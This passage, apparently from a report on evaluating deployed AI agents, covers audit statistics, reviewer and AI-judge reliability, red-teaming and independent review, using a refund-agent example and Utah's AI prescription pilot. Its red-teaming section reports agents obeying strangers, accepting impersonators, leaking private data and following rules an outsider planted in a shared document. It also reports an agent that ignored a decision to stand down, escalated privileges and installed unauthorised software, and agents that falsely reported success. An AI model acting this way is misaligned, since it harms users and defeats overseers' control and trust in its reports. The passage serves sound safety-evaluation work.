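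Suppose the monitor flagged 50 of 1,000 outputs, and the auditor checks a random 100 of the other 950 and finds 2 errors. That 2% error rate suggests the monitor missed about 19 errors among the 950. The 95% range is wide, roughly 2 to 67, because the estimate is based on only two errors.

Now suppose that 30 of the 50 flagged outputs really were wrong. The audit then changes the picture of the monitor completely:

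| | Checking only the 50 flagged outputs | Adding the random audit |
|---|---|---|
| Errors among the 1,000 outputs | 30 | about 49 |
| Error rate | 3.0% | about 4.9% |
| Share of errors that the monitor caught | 100% | about 61% |
| Share of correct outputs that it flagged | 100% | about 2% |

The middle column shows verification bias, which arises when investigators check only the cases that the monitor flagged. The monitor caught every error they know about, so its sensitivity looks perfect. It also flagged every correct output they know about, so it seems to flag all correct work. Checking only flagged cases would produce both figures for any monitor, so neither figure measures how well this one performs.

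To avoid this bias, someone has to decide what the right outcome was without relying on the monitor. Salako and Muhammad point out that this is hard when a monitor has intervened. If a driverless car brakes and nothing bad happens, the braking may not have been necessary, so investigators have to reconstruct what would have happened without it. Likewise, if a supervisor overrules a refusal and the customer leaves happy, the refusal may still have been correct under the shop's policy.

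In the original shop trial, nobody flagged anything, so the audit sample has to be drawn from all 1,000 outputs. If an auditor reads a random 100 and finds no errors, the 1,000 could still contain up to 28, at 95% confidence. Reading 300 without finding an error would lower that limit to 8.

Automatic checks can miss many defects. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) audited their own company's agent, which takes food and drink orders. The automatic pass/fail check flagged none of 100 generated test conversations, but a full human review confirmed 23 distinct defects. Across the company's tests, the defects included items in the cart that the customer had not ordered and orders that failed to go through after the customer confirmed them.

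The check had missed them because it responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules. In a later analysis, a separate AI judge had written notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, but the company had not connected those notes to the pass mark. The check's sensitivity *s* was close to zero, and the corrected bound 3/(*n* × *s*) grows without limit as *s* approaches zero, so the 100 passes gave no information about the error rate.

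Random samples are inefficient when errors are rare. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives an example in which 20 of 1,000 outputs are defective, so a random sample of 100 contains about two defects. The shop can sample risky cases more heavily if it corrects for the oversampling afterwards. Suppose the 950 unflagged outputs are 150 refusals and 800 approvals, and the auditor finds 6 errors in 60 refusals and none in 40 approvals. The right estimate is 10% of 150, or 15 missed errors. Treating the audit as a simple random sample would give 6% of 950, or 57.

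### How reliable human reviewers are

Auditors miss errors too. If the shop's auditor notices only 80% of the errors in her sample, the 2 she found imply a total of 2.5, and the estimate of missed errors rises from 19 to about 24. The shop should therefore plant errors in her sample as well. Reliance on human reviewers is common. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 deployed agent systems, which found that 74% rely primarily on human evaluation.

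Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestions even when they are wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested a related problem by giving 36 people six programming tasks each, to do with a coding agent. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code had a planted defect that passed the automatic checks, and the researchers warned participants in the instructions that those checks covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed 28 of 71 planted defects, or 39%. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5, so a reviewer's confidence is a poor substitute for testing whether they catch defects.

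Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners fixed 17%, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Alertness seemed to fade quickly. When the defect came directly after a task with a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Still, it is a reason to space out planted errors, since a supervisor who has just caught one may be unusually watchful.

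Scientists using agents in real work also catch only some of the errors. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) reports three experiments in which the human detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the assisting agents' errors. These figures probably understate what the scientists could have caught, because other agents found many of the errors. The human checks were still useful because people could see when a result made no scientific sense, whereas agents often diagnosed problems through code and logs.

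Better displays may not solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies in which people missed small but important errors in an agent's record of its steps. A new interface helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on accuracy. What reviewers see first may matter more. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites evidence that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. The shop's auditor could therefore read the customer's order and the policy, decide what the customer was owed, and only then look at the agent's reply.

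Fatigue is another reason to test reviewers under working conditions. The Swiss aviation-security research centre CASRA (2018) describes a study of planted threat images in which screeners' hit rate fell by 2% after ten minutes under a high workload, then declined faster as the shift went on. The EU limits X-ray screening to 20 minutes at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how performance changes over time. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands suggests that the decline may be steeper for people approving an agent's actions. A test that plants errors only at the start of a shift would miss this effect.

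Reviewers also disagree with each other. In one batch of Zhang and colleagues' tests, reviewers raised 147 suspected issues, and a second, sceptical check confirmed 85. Having two people judge the same outputs reveals such disagreement, but the percentage on which they agree can be misleading when most outputs are fine. In an example from Jarmak, two reviewers each pass 90 of 100 outputs and agree on 90. If each had handed out the same number of passes at random, they would still have agreed on about 82. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance they achieved:

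κ = (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance, so 0.44 is only moderate. Even high agreement doesn't show that reviewers catch errors, because two reviewers who pass everything agree 100% of the time.

### How reliable AI judges are

Many developers have a language model review the agent's work, which costs little enough to cover every output. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) found that when an AI judge repeated its judgments, it agreed with itself on 98.2% of cases but with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2%. The judge was not necessarily wrong in every disagreement, since benchmarks can contain errors too, but the result shows that running the same judge twice does not check its accuracy.

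AI judges do much better with narrow questions and explicit criteria. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), a judge with detailed rubrics matched human judgments on 96% of 941 decisions, with a kappa of about 0.90. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found that AI judges agreed strongly with human annotators on specific checks, such as whether a coding agent had damaged its working environment. The same judges struggled to decide whether the agent had followed its instructions, because that required tracking all of the agent's actions through a long log.

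Judging overall success is particularly hard when the agent wrongly reports that it succeeded. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested how well five judge models could tell these false successes from real ones in customer-service tasks. None scored above 0.65 on AUROC, a measure on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Giving the judge a full description of the task did not help. The shop would probably do better to ask "does the delivery date in the reply match the order record?" than "did the agent handle this well?"

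The judge also needs the relevant evidence. When Mohammadi showed the small model every step of the refund process and told it to check each one, it caught all the faults that had previously been hidden from it and flagged none of 100 correct runs. But it still usually missed promises the agent invented in its reply. Larger models may do better, but the shop can find out only by testing the judge it plans to use on the kinds of error the shop faces.

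Judges built on different models can err in opposite directions. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) examined cases that most judging methods got wrong. In 71 of the 78 such cases for judges built on Qwen models, the judges accepted a failed run. In 30 of the 48 for judges built on GPT models, they rejected a successful one. Accepting failed runs is more dangerous in a safety trial because the failures are recorded as successes.

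Even a good reviewer may check less if it believes the agent is reliable. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, had one AI model check another's briefs, each containing nine figures from company filings. When the reviewer knew the drafter's true error rate, it let no wrong figures through. When Lijo understated that rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief and passed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs. The experiment used one AI reviewer and does not show how people would respond, but it is a good reason not to tell any reviewer, human or AI, that the agent has already proved safe.

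### Harms that appear after the trial

Reviewers who judge a chat on the day it happens cannot see harm that occurs later. If the agent promises a customer a refund, the customer may not discover until next month's bank statement that the shop never paid it. Lijo describes the same problem in studies of how much time AI saves. A worker who skips the checking finishes sooner, but whoever finds the mistake has extra work to do, which offsets part of the time saved.

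The timing of measurements can also bias a comparison. The FDA gives the example of two painkillers, one that works quickly and one that lasts longer. Measuring pain early favours the fast drug, and measuring it later favours the other. Similarly, an agent that answers customers in seconds but breaks its promises will look better on the day of the chat than after the broken promises are discovered.

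If complaints take 30 days to arrive, a report written on the last day of a four-week trial will contain none, whatever the agent did. The shop should follow every case for the same length of time, as the AMIE team did when it reviewed patients' charts after eight weeks.

Waiting for complaints is a weak way to monitor errors, because many customers never complain. If one in five wrongly refused customers complains, complaints have a sensitivity of 20%, and no complaints in 1,000 cases gives an upper bound of 1.5% on the rate of wrongful refusals. Contacting a random sample of refused customers would find errors that complaints miss.

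Incomplete follow-up also reduces the number of cases the shop can count. Suppose the shop needs to follow each request for 42 days but publishes its report 56 days after the trial began. Only the 500 or so requests from the first two weeks have had their full 42 days, so even with perfect detection the upper bound is 0.6% instead of 0.3%. Waiting another two weeks would let the shop count all 1,000.

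## Challenging the agent deliberately during the trial

Even with perfect monitoring and long follow-up, a trial shows only how the agent handled the requests that happened to arrive. Most of the kitchenware shop's customers are honest and want an ordinary refund. Cases that could do serious harm are rarer, so the shop has to create some itself. This is red-teaming, security specialists' term for deliberately trying to make a system fail. It tests the agent rather than the monitor, which is what planted errors test.

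### Why ordinary use is not enough

Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls by agents built on its models, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a trial with 1,000 tool calls would include about 8 irreversible ones. If all 8 went well, the 95% upper bound on the error rate for irreversible actions would still be 31%. A refund agent probably takes irreversible actions more often, but other kinds of difficult cases may be just as rare.

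The shop could create five kinds of difficult case:

| Challenge | Example at the shop | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile user | A customer poses as the owner and asks for another customer's address | Refuse and alert staff |
| Conflicting instructions | The policy page allows 30 days, but the order email promised 60 | Ask staff which applies |
| Missing information | The order has no delivery date | Ask for the date instead of guessing |
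| Broken tool | The payment tool reports success but pays nothing | Check the account before confirming the refund |
| Unusual but innocent content | A customer pastes in an article praising shops that never ask for receipts | Treat the article as information, not as an instruction |

Testing only with hostile users would miss much unsafe behavior. In *OpenAgentSafety*, Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues (2025) gave seven models 356 simulated office tasks with real software tools. Claude Sonnet 3.7 behaved unsafely in 30% of the tasks with a malicious user, but in 85.7% of those with entirely innocent requests. Its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, did better on innocent requests and worse on malicious ones. Both models are now old, but the results are a good reason to retest both kinds of request whenever the model changes.

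Small changes in the wording of a task can also lead an agent to cause harm. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that slightly rewords ordinary computer tasks, watches what an agent does, and rewords them again. In one example, an agent that was supposed to set up a single restricted account instead turned on password login for the whole system, which made the system easier to attack. The program drew harmful behaviour from Claude 4.5 Haiku in up to 72.5% of the starting scenarios in one group of tasks. Because the program was searching for failures, this figure doesn't measure how often the agent harms users in ordinary use.

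Tests with broken tools need an exact description. The procedure in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) introduces a fault into 20% of tool calls by default, then allows up to three retries, which succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail in 10.5% of those cases (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so only about 2% of all calls fail permanently. Reporting only the 20% figure would make the test sound much harsher than it was.

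Whether the agent could have noticed the fault also matters. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that two runs can have the same fault and the same outcome, but the agent may have seen evidence of the fault in only one. If the payment tool wrongly reports that a refund succeeded, an agent that never sees the customer's account again has little chance to notice. Confirming the refund is a worse mistake if the agent has seen that the balance didn't change.

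### One failure proves more than many failed attempts

A confirmed failure proves that the agent can fail in that way under the stated conditions. If testers try a hundred times without making the agent fail, they have shown only that they didn't find a failure with the time and access they had. Neither result gives an error rate for normal use.

If a trick works on 1% of tries, testers who try it 50 times have a 61% chance of never seeing it work. With 392 tries, they have a 98% chance of at least one success. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) use this second calculation in *Comparison requires valid measurement* to criticise a published comparison of two attack methods. One method had 392 chances to succeed at each goal and the other had one, so the first would have looked stronger even if the two were equally good. A report that an attack succeeded or failed therefore means little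 without the number of tries.

If testers make 100 attempts and all of them fail, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3% on the success rate. Because the testers chose the attempts, this bound applies only to further attempts drawn in the same way from the same testers' ideas. It does not cover the shop's customers or an attacker with a better idea.

Some attempts fail for reasons that have nothing to do with safety. In *OpenAgentSafety*, agents often got stuck on a login page or a download and never reached the dangerous part of the task. Two experts read a random sample of 100 GPT-4o runs:

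| Experts' verdict | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Unsafe | 71.7% |
| Never reached the danger | 20.7% |
| Safe | 7.6% |

If every run without an unsafe act counted as a pass, GPT-4o would pass 28% of the time. But among the runs that reached the danger, it behaved safely in fewer than 10%. More capable agents will get stuck less often, so an agent that was harmless because it got stuck may become dangerous after an upgrade.

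The testers' instructions also affect what they find. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, then had an AI attacker carry out 22,500 attacks under 45 versions of the instructions. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4% when they did not. They succeeded less often when the instructions defined the harm (15.1%) than when the harm was left undefined (18.7%). These differences may partly reflect other features of the five templates behind the instructions, and human testers might respond differently. Whatever the exact figures, an exercise can't rule out harms that nobody asked the testers to look for.

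### Two weeks of trying to break live agents

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known challenge of this kind. In early 2026, the team set up six AI assistants in a live laboratory environment and invited colleagues to break them. Twenty AI researchers took part over two weeks, making both friendly and hostile requests.

The assistants ran on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, with Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5 as the underlying model. Each had persistent memory, an email account, access to the chat service Discord, and its own virtual machine, which kept it off personal computers. They could run any command on their machines, some with administrator rights, and could rewrite their own operating instructions. Each had an owner, but other people could talk to it too.

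The study describes eleven cases. One is mostly about two agents cooperating well, and another took place after the two weeks. The main failures were:

| Kind of failure | What happened |
|---|---|
| Obeying strangers | An agent gave someone other than its owner a list of 124 emails, then the text of nine unrelated ones |
| Revealing private data | An agent refused to reveal a social security number, but passed on the whole email containing it |
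| Accepting a false identity | An agent mistook an impostor for its owner and deleted its own memory and settings |
| Overreacting | An agent wiped its own email setup to protect a stranger's secret, then wrongly reported that the secret was gone |
| Wasting resources | At a stranger's request, two agents kept up a conversation for at least nine days |
| Following an outsider's rules | An agent removed people from a chat server because of entries that an outsider had put in a shared document |

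Shapira and colleagues chose case studies to establish that serious vulnerabilities exist under realistic conditions, not to estimate how common they are. A single counterexample is enough to show that a vulnerability exists, whereas showing that an agent is robust takes extensive evidence.

The impersonation case shows that failed attempts can mislead. Several researchers tried and failed to pass as an agent's owner, and in one attempt the agent noticed that the account's permanent ID didn't match. Then a researcher found a variant that worked. If the study had ended a little earlier, it might have reported that the agents resisted impersonation.

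The agents also behaved inconsistently. When two agents running on the same model received the same request to move a file, one refused and the other complied. On another occasion, both agents correctly rejected a man who claimed to be their owner and said that someone had stolen his accounts. But they checked his story by sending a question to one of those accounts. A tester who recorded only that the agents resisted the attack would have missed this weakness.

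The study can't establish a failure rate because the researchers did not document every unsuccessful attempt. The agents were also early prototypes that often needed human help, and they had far more access than a refund agent should have. The shop can conclude that its challenges should include impersonation and indirect requests for private data, but not that its own agent would delete its memory for an impostor.

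### A failure after two quiet weeks

*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes an agent that nobody was attacking. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, handled daily operations for a university research group, and could run any command on the group's system. It recommended installing a new software tool. A second agent, whose job was oversight, objected, and the lead researcher decided against the tool. The first agent acknowledged a message to stand down.

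About six hours later, the researcher forwarded the agent a social media thread about the same tool, for discussion. The agent presented the tool as the solution to a problem it had identified. The researcher replied "continué", meaning "keep talking". The agent announced that it would install the tool "with your approval" and began without waiting for an answer. When steps failed, it tried others that needed more privileges, ending with an administrator command that the system blocked. The researcher noticed and stopped it about twelve minutes after the conversation began. By then it had installed 107 unauthorised components and overwritten the register of its existing skills.

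The oversight agent found and removed one unauthorised package the next day, but the rest of the damage was discovered only in a fuller review days later.

The agent had worked with the same access for about two weeks beforehand, and the logs contain no comparable event. A two-week trial ending that morning would have recorded no incidents. If each day counts as one independent chance to fail, 14 days without an incident only put an upper bound of 19% on the daily chance of failure.

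Cuadros and Maiga say that a single case can't establish how common such failures are, or whether the forwarded thread caused this one. The thread came before the failure, but the agent already favoured the tool. Its instructions were to ask first when uncertain but also to "be resourceful before asking", and no technical control enforced the decision to stand down. Cuadros built and operated the system and took part in the incident, though the account rests mainly on logs.

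A controlled experiment could vary the content and keep everything else the same. For example, a team could restore the agent to its earlier state 100 times and forward the thread in only half of the runs. If the agent installed the tool in 20 of the 50 runs with the thread and 2 of the 50 without it, the thread would be a likely cause. If the counts were 20 and 19, the permissive setup would be a better explanation.

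### How to report a challenge

"Experts tried to break the agent and found nothing" could describe an afternoon of polite questions or a month of skilled attacks. Computer security has better habits here. According to *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), security testers and the organisation they test agree on the goals, the assumed attacker, the rules and the reporting requirements, while AI red-teaming has not yet shown the same commitment. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends documenting the attackers' capabilities, their access to tools, whether they may deceive people, and what counts as success. A useful report for the shop might contain the following:

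| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Goals | Find unfair refusals, payments above £100 and leaks of customer data |
| Testers' skills | Two experienced refund clerks and a security specialist, none of whom built the agent |
| Instructions | The full text, or a description if publishing it would help attackers |
| Hours | 60 hours over two weeks |
| Access and rules | Customer chat and invented accounts only; impersonation allowed |
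| Attempts | 400, of 25 kinds; in 310 the agent reached a point where it could fail |
| Failures | 6, of two kinds; the monitor noticed 3 |
| Fixes and retests | What the shop changed and when, and the result of every repeat |

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) explains that direct programming access lets testers automate their attempts, while testing through the consumer product is closer to how people will use the system. The shop may want to give testers both kinds of access, since a determined attacker can automate attempts too.

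A few failed attempts in a retest don't show that a fix worked. Suppose a trick worked once in 50 tries, the shop changed the agent's instructions, and the trick then failed ten times in a row. If the true success rate was 2% and the change did nothing, there was an 82% chance of ten straight failures. The shop would need 149 failures in a row to rule out a rate of 2% or more with 95% confidence. It should also try variations of the trick, because a fix may block only the exact wording that worked before. Since a fix creates a new version of the agent, the shop should also repeat some of the challenges that the old version passed.

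The shop should keep all these attempts out of its ordinary error count. Six failures in 400 attempts does not mean that customers would see a 1.5% error rate, and adding the 394 passes to the trial's 1,000 requests would not show that the agent is safer.

### The objection that challenges are unrealistic

A deliberate challenge tests whether a failure can occur, which is useful to know even if, as a supplier might object, real customers don't behave like red-teamers. That difference is a good reason not to treat the testers' success rate as the customers' error rate. The shop can estimate how often the failure occurs from ordinary use.

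For difficulties that nobody creates on purpose, the shop can sometimes estimate how often they will cause failures in ordinary use by multiplying the agent's failure rate on test requests by the share of ordinary requests that contain the difficulty. Suppose the agent wrongly refuses 30 of 100 test requests in which the courier's delivery date conflicts with the order record, and 2% of ordinary requests contain such a conflict. The shop should then expect the conflict to cause wrong refusals in 0.30 × 0.02 = 0.6% of ordinary requests, or about 6 in every 1,000. This assumes that the test requests are about as hard as real ones. If the testers picked especially confusing examples, the estimate is too high.

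This calculation works badly for hostile users, because they change their behaviour when they find a trick that succeeds. A trick that no customer used during the trial could become common within days if somebody posts it online. The shop should therefore give more weight to how much money such tricks could cost it than to how often they have come up so far.

The objection is strongest when a test gives the agent powers it will never have in use. If the shop's agent can't run commands on a computer, a failure that requires them is irrelevant, and the supplier can show this by pointing to the agent's permissions. A failure that needed only the customer chat is much harder to dismiss.

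## What review by an outside party adds

The kitchenware shop now has an error count, an estimate of its supervisor's sensitivity, an audit and a record of 400 deliberate challenges, but it produced all of these itself and would like to keep the agent. A reviewer who neither works for nor answers to the shop or its supplier could make the results more believable. How much she adds depends on what the shop lets her do. "Independently reviewed" could mean that she checked the arithmetic in a summary, or that she read every conversation and had the power to end the trial.

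### Four separate powers

Reports often fail to distinguish between four powers: collecting the data, deciding what counts as an error, seeing the raw record, and publishing the results or stopping the trial. Someone with an interest in the outcome can use any of these powers to distort the result, often without lying.

Whoever collects the data decides which cases count. Suppose the agent made four errors in its first week and none in the other three, and the shop treats the first week as a set-up period. The shop can truthfully report 750 requests without an error, which gives an upper bound of 0.40% on the error rate. With the first week included, there are four errors in 1,000 requests, and the upper bound is 0.9%.

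Deciding what counts as an error can matter even more. If a strict reader would call ten refusals wrong and the shop's manager thinks all ten were fair, the same 1,000 conversations give an upper bound on the error rate of 1.7% by the reader's count and 0.30% by the manager's. The manager may be sincere, since he wrote the returns policy and knows what he meant by it, but the customers don't know what he meant.

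A reviewer who can't see the raw record can check only whether the shop's figures are consistent. If the shop sends her conversations, it matters who chose them. If 20 of the 1,000 conversations contain a wrong refusal, a random sample of 100 has an 88% chance of including at least one, but 100 that the shop picked as typical may well include none.

A supplier that chooses which trials to publish can invalidate the statistics. Suppose it runs a 100-case pilot in each of twenty shops, with an agent that errs in 3% of cases. Any one pilot has only a 5% chance of finishing without an error, but there is a 62% chance that at least one of the twenty will. If the supplier publishes only that one, readers who apply the rule of three correctly will conclude that the error rate is probably below 3%. Control over when a trial stops has a similar effect, since a shop can end a bad trial early, change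 a few instructions and count what follows as a new trial with a clean record.

### How drug trials divide these powers

Large drug trials usually give these powers to different people. Hospital staff collect the data. A committee of specialists may decide, for example, whether an episode of chest pain counts as a heart attack, without knowing which treatment the patient received. A separate data monitoring board reviews the results while the trial is running. Its members are typically doctors and a statistician who have no other part in the trial and no financial stake in the product.

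The board can see deaths and side effects for each treatment. The company and the doctors running the trial normally can't, which stops them from changing or ending it because of interim results. The board recommends whether to continue, change or stop the trial. The company or the investigators usually make the final decision, but they need a very good reason to ignore a recommendation to stop. Regulators and ethics committees can also intervene. Registering the trial publicly in advance makes it harder to hide a disappointing result.

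Boards agree on their stopping rules beforehand because repeated checks make false alarms more likely. If a drug has no effect and the board tests for a difference five times at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. Boards therefore tend to demand stronger evidence at early checks.

The company often pays the board's members, though, and the board mostly reads summary tables, so it can't see harms that hospital staff never recorded. A similar board at the shop would have missed the 20 customers who accepted a wrong refusal. But it would have kept the shop from being the only one to judge the errors, watch the running total and choose when to stop.

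### Utah's prescription pilot

A pilot in Utah shows what happens when these powers are only partly separate. Since January 2026, an AI system from the company Doctronic has handled renewal requests for about 190 common prescription drugs, including blood pressure tablets and antidepressants. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive state rules for companies that want to test AI products. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Despite the title, the parties signed it in October 2025.

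The patient proves their identity and photographs the prescription label. The AI checks a national pharmacy database, then asks about side effects, other drugs and recent illness. It then approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days, or escalates the request to a physician. It is not allowed to start a new treatment, change an existing one or renew controlled drugs. Pharmacists and patients can also ask for a physician.

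The agreement reduces physician review in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, after the AI has issued it |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, plus an analysis of escalated cases each quarter |

News reports differ on the details. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) counts prescriptions instead of patients, which matters because one patient may renew several. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a 10% sample. That may be a mistake, or the state may have changed the plan, since the agreement lets the office's director approve amendments in writing. If the plan did change, 90% of the renewals that physicians were originally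 going to review in phase two would go unreviewed.

The plan lists what Doctronic should measure in each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but it does not set a level the AI must reach before the next phase. A drug company that left this open could decide what counts as success after seeing the results.

Each month, Doctronic reports to the state how many requests the AI accepted and denied, how many of each a physician reviewed, and how often the physician agreed. The reports also include observations from the company's in-house physicians and redacted excerpts from a random sample of cases. Doctronic must also report complaints and any harm "of which [Doctronic] becomes aware". Patients can complain directly to the state, so the state has at least one source of information that doesn't depend on the company.

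| Power | Large drug trial | Doctronic in phase one |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting the data | Hospital staff | Doctronic |
| Deciding what counts as an error | Specialists who do not know the treatment | Doctronic's physicians, who were reviewing the AI's decisions |
| Seeing the record | The monitoring board sees running results by treatment | Doctronic sees everything, and the state sees monthly figures and excerpts |
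| Stopping the trial | The company or investigators, on the board's advice, or a regulator | The state or Doctronic, at any time and for any reason |

Utah is an outside reviewer because it does not answer to Doctronic, although it also runs the programme that approved the pilot. The main weakness of its review was that most of the evidence came from the company. *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a public web page by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, gave an update about three months into the pilot. The office had received two monthly reports and had heard of no serious safety incidents from Doctronic or the public. Doctronic itself had analysed the cases in which its AI and the physicians disagreed, and rated the risk as "minor-to-moderate" at worst.

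The absence of serious incidents is weak evidence about the AI's safety. A physician was approving every renewal, so a dangerous one would have reached a patient only if both the AI and the physician had made a mistake. Even if all 250 patients had taken part by then, and someone would have noticed any serious harm, the upper bound on the rate of serious harm would be 1.2%, and it would apply to the AI and the physician together.

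A third-party red team found potential vulnerabilities to hostile users. The office replied that the safeguards substantially limit the risk to typical users and block controlled drugs. This reply is more reassuring about ordinary patients than about someone who sets out to obtain a drug they shouldn't have.

### What 91% and 97% agreement mean

In May, Utah published data from the first five months of its AI prescribing pilot. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The first physician to review a recommended renewal agreed with it 91% of the time, and otherwise wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. According to Fierce Healthcare, a second physician then reviewed the cases the first had questioned, and in 97% of all recommended renewals at least one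 of the two found the renewal appropriate.

Together, the two accounts imply roughly this breakdown for every 100 requests:

| What the AI did | What the physicians thought | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | The first physician agreed | 66 |
| Recommended renewal | The first wanted more information, but the second found the renewal appropriate | 4 |
| Recommended renewal | Neither found the renewal appropriate | 2 |
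| Escalated | The escalation was appropriate | 19 |
| Escalated | The escalation was overly cautious | 9 |

The second review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it, because it covered only renewals that the first physician had not approved. If two physicians each questioned a random 9% of renewals, 99% would be approved by at least one of them, but only 83% by both. The 91% from the first review is therefore the better measure of agreement. The 3% that neither physician approved is a useful first estimate of how often the AI was too quick to recommend a renewal.

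*Healthcare AI*, a set of slides the State of Utah prepared for the medical licensing board, describes reviewers as agreeing with the AI as often as with each other. To test that properly, two physicians would have to independently read the same random sample of cases, because second readings of disputed cases alone can't show it.

Neither news account gives the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. If there were 250 requests, the AI recommended about 180 renewals, and about 5 of those had no approval from either physician. The 95% confidence interval for that share would run from 0.9% to 6.4%, without accounting for patients who made several requests.

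The results are still more informative than what the public had when the pilot launched. At that time, a state spokesperson told Axios that Doctronic's data showed its AI matching human doctors in more than 99% of cases. That figure probably comes from a study in Doctronic's proposal, which compared the AI with clinicians in 500 urgent-care consultations and found that their treatment plans agreed in 99.2%. Both of Doctronic's founders co-authored the study, and urgent care is a different task from renewing prescriptions. On actual renewals, the company's physicians initially agreed with the AI only 91% of the time.

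### What a high escalation rate shows

Unlike the shop's count of zero, Utah's 28% escalation rate shows that the escalation mechanism worked and that the AI used it. The rate alone does not show that the AI escalated the right cases, because escalating 28% of requests at random would produce the same rate.

The physicians' judgements help to rule out the possibility that the AI escalated cases at random. They agreed that a physician was needed in 69% of escalated cases, while the first reviewer wanted more information in only 9% of recommended renewals. With random escalation, these shares would have been about equal.

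Because physicians reviewed both groups, the data also give a rough estimate of what share of the cases needing a physician the AI escalated. That share is about 75% if every renewal the first reviewer questioned should have been escalated, and about 90% if only those that neither reviewer approved should have been. The shop can't make a similar estimate from a count of zero unless somebody checks the cases the agent kept.

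Cases the AI fails to escalate matter more as physicians become less involved. At the rates from the first five months, 1,000 requests would include about 20 to 65 renewals that the AI recommended but a physician would have held back. In phase one, the physician can stop these renewals before they reach the pharmacy. In phase three, prescriptions would go straight to the pharmacy, and a 10% sample would include only about 2 to 6 of these renewals.

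Doctronic also has a reason to reduce the escalation rate, because unnecessary escalations take up physicians' time. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Zach Boyd, who heads the state office, considered the AI overly cautious so far. Adam Oskowitz, a Doctronic co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. In its data sheet, the state welcomes caution in a new system and says of such a change that "we aren't rushing to see that happen". If Doctronic lowers the threshold for approval, it will have to measure again how many cases the AI fails to escalate. In a drug trial, the company would not normally see results during the trial that could tempt it to make such a change.

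### Mistakes that the company's physicians could miss

The physicians used the information the AI had gathered to judge whether a renewal was appropriate, but that information may have been incomplete. The pharmacy database shows which drugs a patient has collected, while a full medical record might also show failing kidneys, a recent pregnancy, or a note that another doctor had stopped the drug (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026).

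If the patient doesn't mention a kidney problem, neither the AI nor the reviewing physician may know about it, and both may approve the renewal. Their agreement would then show only that they had read the same incomplete file. The defective database entry in Kim's experiment passed its checks for a similar reason. A better test would give a reviewer the full medical records of some patients, including a random sample of those whose renewals the first physician had approved.

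The American College of Physicians (2026) argued in a letter to the licensing board that agreement rates alone do not establish safety. It wanted independent evaluations of whether the AI misses clinically significant problems, and it worried about automation bias. That concern also applies to phase one if physicians see the AI's recommendation before deciding for themselves.

Some of the most useful findings came from outside the company. Members of Utah's boards of pharmacy and medicine publicly raised concerns about specific drugs on the list. In a memorandum, the state then proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and adding questions about bleeding before renewals of three blood-thinning drugs. The state describes the list in the memorandum as excluding drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, yet it asks for laboratory results for those three drugs and for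 a diuretic. If the company's physicians took the list as given, an agreement rate could not have revealed a problem with it.

The office also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which included the claim that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". It proposed deleting that clause and exempting renewals from a cap on damages, set at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. Liability also affects safety evidence, because a company that must pay for harm has more reason to look for it.

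### Objections and a later review

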